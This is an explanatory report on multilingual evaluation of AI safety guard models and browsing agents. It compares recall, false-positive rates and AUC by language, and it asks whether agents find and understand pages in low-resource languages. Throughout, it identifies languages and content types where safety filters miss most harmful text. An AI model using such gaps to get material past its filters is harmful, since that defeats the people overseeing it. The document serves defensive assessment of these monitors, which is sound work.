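Researchers have measured how much harmful text several open guard models catch in each language. This is closer to what an assessor needs than any jailbreak rate, but the published scores differ in what they measure. They may cover users' requests or models' answers, and the text may come from native speakers or translation software. A score may also depend only partly on recall, the share of harmful text that the guard catches.

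### What the guard classified, and who translated it

Most evaluations test a guard on either prompts (users' requests) or responses (models' answers), and the same guard can do much worse on one than on the other. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, which was tuned on English data. The guard's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 86.3 in English and 50.0 in Japanese on prompts. The gap was smaller on responses, where it scored 87.3 in English and 71.1 in Japanese, perhaps because a response gives the guard more text to judge. A page retrieved by a browsing agent is neither a prompt nor a response, so neither set of scores applies to it directly.

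Much of the evidence comes from PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark that Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PolyGuard*. They built it from 1,709 English conversations, which GPT-4o translated into 16 other languages. Ten of these are European, and the rest are Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The translations kept the safety labels of the English originals. For each language, three annotators checked 50 items drawn from the training and test data. Their majority verdicts on the original and the translation agreed almost perfectly (0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so translation rarely changed whether a text looked harmful. But individual annotators often disagreed about which texts were harmful (0.46 on the same scale), so some of a guard's apparent misses are texts that many people would judge harmless.

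*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found that most relied at least partly on translation. The quality of these translations varies widely. In the LinguaSafe benchmark, the Bengali translations had an error rate of 71% before models and people corrected them, and 12% afterward. A faulty translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which makes a guard's recall look too low. Recall can also look too high if the translations are clean and formal, because real pages contain slang, mixed languages and odd spellings.

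### High scores with poor recall

Meta's Llama Guard 3 shows that a guard can have high accuracy but poor recall. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, ran it on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, with all languages pooled, and report 92.1% accuracy, 96.2% precision and 57.5% recall.

These figures imply that about 177 of every 1,000 responses were harmful. The guard flagged about 102 of those and missed 75. It also wrongly flagged about 4 of the 823 harmless responses and passed the other 819. It therefore classified 102 + 819 = 921 responses correctly, which gives the accuracy of 92.1%. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 82.3%. Accuracy is high here mainly because most of the responses are harmless.

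F1 is stricter, because it ignores the harmless texts that a guard correctly passes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Llama Guard 3, the F1 is 2 × 0.962 × 0.575 / (0.962 + 0.575), or 0.72. That is a better warning than 92.1%, but high precision still makes up for some of the missing recall. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, while its loose mode counts it as safe. On the same responses, Bai and colleagues measured an F1 of 80.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version in strict mode and 78.9 in loose mode, with miss rates of 15.1% and 28.7%. Comparing only F1 would hide the fact that the guard lets through almost twice as many harmful responses in loose mode.

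Averaging scores across languages can hide large differences between them. Mustafa and Wu cite results from RabakBench, a test set for Singapore, in which the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3 in Tamil. The mean of the two scores is about 41, which is far from both.

A table with one row per language solves this problem, but some language will come last even if the guard model is equally accurate in all of them. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated ten languages with 100 test cases each and a true error rate of 10% in every one. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. They estimate that detecting one language with a true error rate 10 points higher than the others takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting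 a 5-point difference takes about 800. For a miss rate, only harmful cases count towards these numbers.

Comparisons between papers need similar caution. Kumar and colleagues report an F1 of 65.7 for Llama Guard 3 on PolyGuardPrompts responses, while Bai and colleagues, using a different procedure, report 72.0. A five-point difference between two guards therefore means little unless one team tested both in the same way.

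### An English-centred guard and its multilingual successor

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA provide the clearest comparison of recall by language. They compare the English-centred Nemotron guard with a successor that they trained in nine languages. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives each guard's recall on harmful prompts from three benchmarks. XSafety covers 14 categories of safety problem. MultiJail is the set of 315 requests that native speakers translated for Deng and colleagues. Aya Red-teaming contains harmful prompts collected separately in each language.

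| Benchmark | Language | English-centred guard | Multilingual guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | English | 70.1% | 80.7% |
| XSafety | Chinese | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| XSafety | Japanese | 11.2% | 50.0% |
| MultiJail | English | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| MultiJail | Chinese | 54.9% | 92.7% |
| MultiJail | Thai | 46.3% | 91.1% |
| MultiJail | Arabic | 43.5% | 89.2% |
| Aya | English | 81.5% | 90.2% |
| Aya | Hindi | 55.1% | 95.2% |
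| Aya | Arabic | 27.9% | 93.7% |

The XSafety figures are the most dramatic and the least reliable. The English-centred guard's recall and F1 imply a precision of about 81% in English and 100% in every other language. The most likely explanation is that the English set contains prompts labelled harmless, while in the other languages every prompt counts as harmful. The percentages fit this, since the English ones match a set of 1,044 harmful prompts and the Chinese and Japanese ones match sets of 2,800. If this explanation is right, a guard that correctly passes a harmless prompt is scored as correct in English but as missing a harmful prompt in Japanese.

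Counting flagged prompts instead avoids the problem, provided that the English set also has 2,800 prompts in total. The English-centred guard flagged about 909 prompts in English, 683 in Chinese and 314 in Japanese. Its Japanese count is about a third of its English count, whereas its recall figures suggest a sixth. The multilingual guard flagged about 1,176 prompts in English, 1,386 in Chinese and 1,399 in Japanese, so the labels probably explain its apparent drop from 81% to 50%. XSafety results also differ greatly between papers. Kumar and colleagues report an average F1 of 35 for PolyGuard outside English, and Joshi and colleagues report 62, although the two teams may not have averaged over the same languages.

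MultiJail has the same fault on a small scale, since its English figures match a count of 281 harmful prompts out of 315. After the same correction, the English-centred guard flagged 86% of all the prompts in English and 43% in Arabic, so the gap remains. In Aya, every prompt counts as harmful in every language, but the prompts differ between languages and could be harder in some. Llama Guard 3 provides a rough check, with a recall of 62.5% on the English prompts and 57.7% on the Arabic ones. Its recall should have fallen much further if the Arabic prompts were simply harder. Most of the Nemotron guard's 54-point loss in Arabic is therefore due to the guard rather than the prompts.

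In the MultiJail results, one guard also got worse in Thai after an update. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 caught 96.1% of the harmful prompts in English and 62.9% in Thai. Version 3.3 caught 95.7% in English but only 39.4% in Thai, or 56.2% when it reasoned before answering. An assessor who had tested version 3.1 in Thai would need to retest after the update, even though the English result barely changed.

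### Guards that developers built for many languages

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in the same 17 languages as their benchmark. The best-scoring of its three versions, which has 7 billion parameters, has an F1 of 87.1 on the benchmark's prompts and 74.1 on its responses. In the nine of these languages that Joshi and colleagues tested, its F1 on prompts ranged only from 83.0 in Hindi to 87.5 in English. The benchmark favours PolyGuard because Kumar and colleagues produced the training data in much the same way. On MultiJail, which they did not produce, PolyGuard missed 3.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 15.2% in Arabic.

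*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two easily confused guard models with 0.8 billion parameters each, an English one and a multilingual one called HaloGuard 2.0-Poly. The results by language are for Poly and cover responses. Poly scores a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and can stop the response partway through.

| Language or group | Miss rate | False positive rate | F1 |
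|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |
| Average over 17 languages | 7.5% | 6.1% | 83.1 |

Each language has about 283 harmful responses, so the guard missed roughly 63 in Hindi and 13 in English. The true miss rate is probably between 18% and 27% in Hindi and between 3% and 8% in English, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Hindi also has the highest false positive rate. The guard wrongly flagged about 183 harmless Hindi responses, so nearly half of its alarms in that language were false. These false alarms lower the Hindi F1 more than the misses do, but the score of 64.2 alone doesn't show which error is the larger problem.

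The absolute miss rates are probably too low. Lenin and colleagues generated new training examples from an earlier version's failures on PolyGuardPrompts, then tested the improved guard on the same benchmark, where the average miss rate fell from 31.7% to 7.5%. They report that the guard's main multilingual training set shares no prompt–response pair with the benchmark, but a guard can still learn patterns specific to a benchmark from examples modelled on it. On WildGuardTest, the English set that PolyGuardPrompts is based on, the English version of HaloGuard missed 30.1% of harmful responses. The gap between Hindi and English is more informative than the 4.6% miss rate for English, though the extra training may have changed the gap too.

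Qwen3Guard has the widest advertised coverage, at 119 languages, but that number describes the developer's aim and doesn't measure recall in any one of them. In the comparison by Lenin and colleagues, its 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions have average F1 scores of 78.1 and 77.6 on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. SingGuard, from Ant Group, is a guard model that lets operators add rules in plain language. Its largest version has a recall of 88.6% on PolyGuardPrompts prompts and 87.6% on responses. Bai and colleagues usefully report recall and precision alongside F1, but their main tables pool the languages, so readers can't see the results for the weakest one.

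OpenAI released the two open gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025 to classify text according to whatever written policy the operator supplies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results in 14 languages, but they come from a translated general-knowledge exam, which OpenAI notes does not directly assess classification. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 80.9% on average, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The smaller model scored 52.6% in Yoruba. A model that can't follow exam questions in Yoruba will probably also miss hazardous text in it, but a model that scores well may still fail to flag hazardous text it understands. Lenin and colleagues cite a classification result for the smaller model, an F1 of 80.0 on PolyGuard responses, but it is an average over all languages and comes from a slightly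 different version of the test.

Most of these results concern widely used languages. Neither Mongolian nor Amharic is among the 17 in PolyGuardPrompts. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks, 7 of which focus on low-resource languages, and found that the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, are largely absent from safety evaluation. Recall in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, can be 18 points below English, so an assessor has no good reason to expect better in Mongolian without a test.

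### Why recall falls

English training data is the best-supported cause. The two Nemotron guards share a base model, so its Arabic ability can't explain why one catches 28% of Aya's harmful Arabic prompts and the other 94%. Joshi and colleagues got most of the improvement by adding plain machine-translated examples, which raised Arabic recall to 86%. The base model could already process Arabic well enough, but safety training on English examples did not transfer well to Arabic prompts.

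English-only tuning may even make a guard worse at judging multilingual prompts. Joshi and colleagues also used the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B as a guard, with instructions but no safety tuning of their own. Its average F1 on prompts in nine languages was 77.6, compared with 63.9 for the guard that NVIDIA had tuned on English. Both scored about 79 on responses. One possible explanation is that the tuning taught the guard to associate harm with English wording, which matters most in short prompts.

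Machine-translated examples close much of the gap but have faults of their own. Translation models sometimes refuse harmful text or soften it. Mustafa and Wu describe a case in which ChatGPT declined to translate some unsafe content and altered other parts. Joshi and colleagues used Google Translate, which does not refuse, then translated each text back into English and discarded it if an English guard gave the back-translation a different label. This removes bad translations, but it also removes good ones whose meaning was damaged only in the back-translation. The guard being trained then gets fewer examples that depend on idiom or local reference, which are among those it most needs. Labels on translated data can also be less detailed. HaloGuard's English training data marks where harm begins in an answer, whereas its multilingual data only labels the whole answer.

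A third possible cause is the way models split text into tokens. A tokenizer trained mainly on English keeps common English words whole but may cut a Hindi or Amharic word into several pieces. Each piece carries less meaning, and the model has seen it in fewer contexts. The passage also uses more of the guard's input limit than it would in English. Splitting can also affect rules that count tokens. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly raises an alarm when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. Three tokens might be three words in English but only part of one word in Hindi, which could make false alarms more likely. None of the evaluations above isolates the effect of splitting, so how much it contributes, if at all, is unknown.

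Finally, developers usually apply one threshold to all languages, even when a guard's scores run higher in some than in others. Sabadin and colleagues found this problem in an open toxicity classifier that flags any text scoring 0.5 or more. Its typical score on harmless test sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so the shared threshold largely determined which error was more common in each language. In French, the classifier missed 54% of the hateful statements and flagged 42% of the harmless sentences. In Portuguese, it missed 25% of the hateful statements and flagged 58% of the harmless sentences.

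How much a new threshold would help depends on how well the guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. The standard measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A guard that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. If recall in a language is low but AUC is high, the guard separates the texts well and the threshold is too high. If AUC is close to 0.5, moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms. The toxicity classifier's AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so a separate threshold for each language would have helped little.

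### Languages with both kinds of error

A guard model can have its highest rates of both misses and false alarms in the same language, as HaloGuard does in Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in eleven languages for this pattern. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose sentences were written or checked by native-speaking experts. One set contained about 140 hateful statements per language, none with slurs, swearing or open insults. The other contained harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it. The table shows the three guard models' results in English and their two weakest languages. The Hindi sentences are in Latin script, which is common in informal writing online.

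| Guard | Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful statements missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | English | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Arabic | 43.4% | 49.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Hindi (Latin script) | 22.7% | 72.1% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Hindi (Latin script) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |
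| PolyGuard 7B | English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Hindi (Latin script) | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of the hateful statements in Arabic, nearly three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers would have more harmless text blocked and get less protection. The evidence for the weaker protection is stronger than for the extra blocking. PolyGuard's misses differed between languages by well more than chance would produce, while its false positive rates, by Sabadin and colleagues' calculation, differed by about as much as chance would produce.

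In Latin-script Hindi, all three guards flagged the fewest harmless sentences but missed the largest number of hateful ones. An operator who tracked only false alarms would conclude that the guards worked best in Hindi.

The gap between languages grew as the guards improved. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the 8-billion-parameter version and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best and worst languages widened from 0.20 for the small guard to 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard. In both Arabic and Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard missed more hateful statements than the small one. A developer's report that a new guard is better on average may therefore be true even if the guard is no better in these two languages.

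Only the two versions of Qwen3Guard allow a direct comparison of size, so this observation about three models is not yet a general rule. The test is also unusually hard and lies outside the guards' main task of judging requests to a chatbot. The three authors have a commercial interest because they are involved in a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, although they tested none of its products. But Arabic readers who labelled the same sentences reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 0.86, so the guards' failure in Arabic is not due to unreadable test material.

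### From general harm to technical material

Almost all of these tests cover insults, hate speech, crime and other general harms. The two largest categories in the English data behind PolyGuard are non-violent crime and hate. SingGuard's rules include a cybersecurity category, but its multilingual scores combine all categories. None of these evaluations reports recall by language for chemical, biological or cyber material, and neither does OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent. An assessor should ask the developer whether such figures exist.

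Technical material could narrow the gap or widen it. A laboratory protocol in Mongolian may contain Latin species names, chemical formulas and quantities that a guard recognises in any language. Hate speech offers fewer such clues and depends more on idiom, so recall could fall less on technical pages than the hate-speech results suggest. But separating a dangerous protocol from an ordinary one takes expert knowledge, and a guard may have seen few examples of either. OpenAI states that it trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and that dedicated classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform them.

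The clues that help a guard notice a technical subject could also raise its false positive rate. A guard might flag every Mongolian page that names a pathogen, including the veterinary bulletin that a historian needs. A test set therefore needs harmless technical pages in each language as well as hazardous ones. In 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, the developers did not assess false positives.

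## Establishing whether the agent finds foreign-language pages and understands them

A guard model that misses most hazardous text in Yoruba adds little risk if the agent never opens Yoruba pages or can't understand them. Finding and understanding need separate tests, because an agent can be good at one and bad at the other, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which is weak. Neither test requires hazardous material. An agent that can find an obscure Yoruba page about football and report its contents can probably do the same for other subjects, although technical vocabulary may make this harder.

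### Whether agents search in other languages

An agent given a question in English might search only in English. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 200 questions that each require at least two languages. Its questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts in which many people and places have names in only a few languages. One question requires identifying the town of Čelinac from two clues. The first leads through a church whose name the database gives in French, and the second through a person whose name it gives in Serbian. The names that make a second language necessary have no English or Chinese form in the database. Zeng and colleagues also ran single-language Google searches and dropped any question whose answer appeared in the results.

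Ten models attempted every question in English, in Chinese and in a third language connected with one of the clues. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, at 33.8%. Zeng and colleagues then identified where each failed run first went wrong.

| First failure | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the language of the question, or in English | 5.8% |
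| Switched, but only to languages that were no use | 22.2% |
| Reached some of the needed languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Reached all the needed languages but lost the chain of evidence | 32.3% |
| Brought up the answer's page and still answered wrongly | 1.9% |

Agents search in other languages when English is not enough. When the question was in English, staying in English accounted for only 2.9% of errors. This share was highest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 15.5%, but that model also made the fewest errors overall. More often, agents chose the wrong languages or stopped too early. The median share of queries in the languages the question required was 25% in successful runs and 14% in failed runs.

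Even when an agent searches in the wrong language, the retrieval filter has to classify the pages it opens. An agent that searches in Polish when the evidence is in Ukrainian, for example, will open Polish pages. The filter may therefore have to handle languages with no obvious connection to the user's question.

These percentages describe failed runs on questions that force a switch, so they don't show how often an agent leaves English for an ordinary question with plenty of English sources. That probably happens much less often. The 5.8% may also be slightly too high, because Zeng and colleagues identified a page's language from its web address. This works well for Wikipedia but less well elsewhere, so they could have missed a foreign page that an English query brought up. The 33 third languages were mostly European and included none from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. The benchmark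 is good evidence that agents will switch languages, but weak evidence of how well they find pages in a language like Amharic.

### How much of the evidence the agent finds

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured evidence recall directly in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*. Their benchmark, Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus, appeared in June 2026. It adapts an English test with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of documents, in which people had marked the documents that support each answer. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to translate these supporting documents into 11 languages and left the questions in English. Each question's evidence is in one language. Each of the 11 languages has 69 or 70 questions, as does a group whose evidence stayed in English. The agent must answer in English, so the test reproduces the case where an agent uses a foreign-language page to answer an English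 request in English.

Bilingual experts rated 200 translated documents in each language for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Every average was above 4 out of 5, although accuracy was lower in Zulu (4.10) and Yoruba (4.12) than in Portuguese (4.89).

The table covers three agents. Qwen3.6 is an open 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the strongest agent in the study, and GPT-OSS-20B is a small open model from OpenAI. For the evidence recall figures, the agents used the same search tool, which matches queries to documents by meaning.

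| Language of the evidence | Evidence recall, Qwen3.6 | Evidence recall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Oracle accuracy, Qwen3.6 | Oracle accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| German | 37.0% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 88.4% |
| Spanish | 39.9% | 63.8% | 89.9% | 87.0% |
| French | 35.2% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 89.9% |
| Portuguese | 29.4% | 60.5% | 95.7% | 89.9% |
| Chinese | 27.9% | 56.9% | 91.4% | 80.0% |
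| Korean | 17.7% | 47.0% | 85.5% | 66.7% |
| Japanese | 12.3% | 40.1% | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| Swahili | 23.7% | 51.3% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| Wolof | 20.5% | 42.7% | 87.0% | 60.9% |
| Yoruba | 15.4% | 44.2% | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Zulu | 12.4% | 34.4% | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Average, seven other high-resource languages | 28.5% | 56.8% | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| Average, four low-resource languages | 18.0% | 43.1% | 87.3% | 69.9% |

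Of the evidence available in each language group, Qwen3.6 found 49% in English, 28% in the other high-resource languages and 18% in the low-resource ones. When it had to search for itself, its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 18% and 11%. This agent's poor search outside English therefore gives a good deal of accidental protection against hazardous pages in those languages.

The protection an agent gets from missing foreign-language pages shrinks as agents improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 43% of the evidence in the low-resource languages, nearly as much as Qwen3.6 found in English. That was 57% of its own recall in English, compared with 37% for Qwen3.6. When Lu and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its searches per question rose from 2 to 29 and its evidence recall in the cross-lingual test rose from 9% to 33%. An assessor who measures evidence recall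 with a small search budget will therefore underestimate it for users who can pay for more searches.

Finding foreign-language pages depends as much on the search tool as on the agent. With a traditional keyword search, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's evidence recall was 69% in English, 3% in Chinese and under 1% in Korean, but 25% in Yoruba and 19% in Swahili. Yoruba and Swahili probably did better because they use the Latin alphabet, so many names look the same as in an English query. If so, keyword search would do badly with Mongolian, which is usually written in Cyrillic, and with Amharic, which has its own script. The number of speakers or web pages a language has is a poor guide to how well keyword search will find pages in it.

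Two features of the test make evidence harder to find than it might be on the web. Lu and colleagues translated only the supporting documents, so the misleading ones are still in English and compete with them in the results of an English query. The language of the evidence also has no evident connection to the question's subject. A question about an American actor might have all its evidence in Zulu, which gives the agent no reason to search in Zulu, whereas a question about Mongolian herders would suggest searching in Mongolian. But the fixed collection can also make evidence easier to find, because it is certain to contain the evidence, while a commercial search engine may index few pages in a small language.

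Evidence recall is also a stricter measure than a risk assessment needs. Each question has about six supporting documents on average, so an agent that finds one of them has a recall of about 17%. That one page is enough if it contains the hazardous part. An assessor should therefore record how often the agent finds any relevant page, as well as the average share it finds.

The pages an agent cites are a poor guide to the pages its searches returned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited 61% of the supporting documents when the evidence was in English and 48% in the cross-lingual test. Some of that drop comes from documents it never found, but Lu and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent retrieved the right document and cited another. Counting foreign sources in finished answers would miss those cases.

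Training aimed at the search itself can narrow the gap further. In *MARS*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose a language at each step and to search collections of text directly with typed commands. Such searches can miss documents that spell a name differently from its correct translation. The MARS system takes the spelling from documents the agent has already found, and the training rewards the agent for reusing it. This cut the share of searches that returned nothing to 24%, from 32% when the model translated the names itself. The larger model, with 9 billion parameters, answered 37.6% of questions exactly right in five languages absent from its training, compared with 35.6% for the best earlier method. The gain is modest, and all the languages have large written literatures, but achieving it required only a small model and a few thousand training questions.

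The open web is harder than any of these collections. For *HYPERBROWSECOMP*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had fluent speakers write 423 very difficult questions in 13 languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash with Google's built-in search scored highest, at 31.7%. On a sample of 30 questions, it answered 13 correctly and native speakers answered 15, so its low score reflects the difficulty of the questions more than any special weakness of the agent. Switching to Exa's search tool cut Gemini's score to 22.2% but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 19.2% to 26.7%. A model's result with one search tool therefore can't be assumed to hold with another. Aji and colleagues warn that the questions may be harder in some languages than in others, so the scores can't be used to rank languages.

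About 64% of their questions need evidence from something other than plain text, such as a video, a scanned book or a map. Agents already answer some of these questions, and a text-only retrieval filter would not check the decisive part of the source.

### What the agent can do with a page it has found

Lu and colleagues tested understanding separately from search by giving each agent all the supporting documents. Qwen3.6 then answered 93% of questions correctly when the evidence was in English, 90% in the other high-resource languages and 87% in the low-resource ones. This agent had trouble finding pages in Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba, but used them almost as well as English pages once it had them.

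NVIDIA's English-centred guard model caught far fewer harmful prompts in Chinese than in English, whereas Qwen3.6's oracle accuracy was almost the same in the two languages. The two measures are not on the same scale, but they show that a language can badly weaken a filter while hardly affecting the agent it protects.

Each language had different questions, which explains some of the variation between rows of the table. With 69 questions, chance can also move accuracy by 8 to 10 points either way. The most reliable comparison uses all 830 questions, which Lu and colleagues ran both with English evidence and in the cross-lingual version. Qwen3.6's oracle accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.2%, GPT-OSS-120B's from 94.7% to 85.3% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 90.4% to 77.6%. Some questions kept their English evidence in the cross-lingual version, so the loss on translated evidence alone is slightly larger.

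Agents therefore differ widely in how well they can use a page in a low-resource language. GPT-OSS-20B answered 91% of the questions with English evidence but only 70% of those with low-resource evidence, and 61% when the evidence was in Wolof. A developer who builds on a small model gets some protection from hazardous pages in these languages because the model understands them less well, but will lose that protection when upgrading to a better model.

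Agents generally still understand pages in other languages, but Qwen3.6 had more trouble with Japanese and Zulu. Its oracle accuracy was 74% in Japanese and 78% in Zulu, and its evidence recall was lowest in those two languages. Zulu had the lowest-rated translations, so the agent may have missed some facts. But the Yoruba translations were almost as poor, and its accuracy there was 94%. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a shortage probably doesn't explain its result. Foreign names change a great deal in Japanese script, and an agent may have trouble recovering the English form, though Lu and colleagues told the judge to accept a correct name in either language. The questions assigned to Japanese may instead have been hard, since the two GPT-OSS agents also did worst on them. Comparing results on the same 69 questions in Japanese and English would show which explanation is right.

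An assessor can avoid the problem by giving the agent the same questions in every language. This takes more runs, but any difference then comes from the language or the translation. Running the questions with no documents would also help, because an agent that already knows an answer will appear to have understood a page it could not read.

Lu and colleagues also tried putting everything, including the question and the agent's instructions, in the language of the evidence. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.3% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, although they had expected it to rise because the agent would no longer have to move between languages. These agents answer questions about foreign pages better when asked in English than when asked in the language of the pages. The English-to-English case is therefore more serious than extrapolating from weak-language requests would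 suggest.

The oracle test still overstates the agent's ability in two ways. Every document it provides is relevant, whereas a real search mixes useful pages with others. The documents are also clean machine translations of general-interest material, without the scanning errors, abbreviations and local terms of an old technical bulletin. CocoonBench provides some evidence that the first difference is not decisive. On the open web, the agent answered correctly 83% of the time when a run had covered the needed languages, followed every branch of the evidence and brought up the page with the answer.

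*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) includes Amharic, which none of the tests above do. It uses six purpose-built, working websites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal, with identical versions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. Agents had to look things up or complete transactions by following links and filling in forms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded in 86.4% of the English tasks. In Amharic, its success rate was 7.3 percentage points lower than in English, compared with drops of 14.7 points for GPT-6 Luna and 16.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Across the four languages other than English, the drops for the three closed models ranged from 1.5 to 16.6 points.

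Open models did far worse. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 64.2% in English to about 31% in Amharic, and Llama 3.1 8B, which lost the most, dropped from 40.9% to about 6%. The instructions were in the site's language, which probably made the tasks harder than they would be with English instructions. Operating a booking form also takes different skills from extracting a procedure from a long document. Still, the results show that even inexpensive commercial models can use Amharic pages well enough to complete most tasks.

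### What "translating internally" means

Research on models' activations supports a loose version of the common explanation for these results, that a model translates foreign text into English internally. Taken literally, that explanation implies that the model contains a hidden English draft.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept. Language-specific features were active near the input. Deeper in the model, largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and these led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language and selected "big", "grand"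 or the Chinese word as the output.

Lindsey and colleagues altered these features to check that the model used them. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it produced the opposite of "hot". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Content and output language are therefore partly separate inside the model, which would allow it to read a procedure in one language and write it in another without composing a translation in between.

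They also measured how far this extends beyond single words. For a paragraph and its translation, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. If each text activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 0.43. In the middle layers, the overlap was much higher for translations than for unrelated paragraphs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. In preliminary follow-up work in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap between English and French grows with text length. They compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs and concluded that the model builds up a fuller representation as it reads, which would mean more overlap for whole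 pages than for short requests.

The difference between large and small models may be one reason a guard can fail on a page that the agent understands, since the guard is usually the smaller model. If a small model connects a Mongolian sentence less strongly with the concepts it learned from English examples, its English safety training will carry over less well. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies compared a guard with the agent it protects.

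Researchers have disagreed about the role of English in how multilingual models work. Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a model's intermediate states are converted into words, English words tend to appear before words in the target language. This result is the main source of the idea that models "think in English". Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the shared features belong to no one language but are linked more strongly to English output, which makes English the default. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether English is necessary. They trained small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model on only the other four languages. In all the 12-layer models, including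 the one without English, features were most widely shared between languages in the middle layers, so a shared internal space can evidently form without English as the intermediary.

Languages also differ in how much of a model's internal machinery they share. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports that, across 29 languages, models partly share the machinery that makes verbs agree with their subjects, most of all between languages that mark agreement in similar ways. In the small model Gemma-2 2B, according to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), most of the same components are active in every language tested, but the pathways differ more between less closely related languages. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models often split Arabic words into small fragments and spent the first few layers putting them back together. Text in a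 language with an unusual grammar and script could lose more information than French text does before it reaches the shared features.

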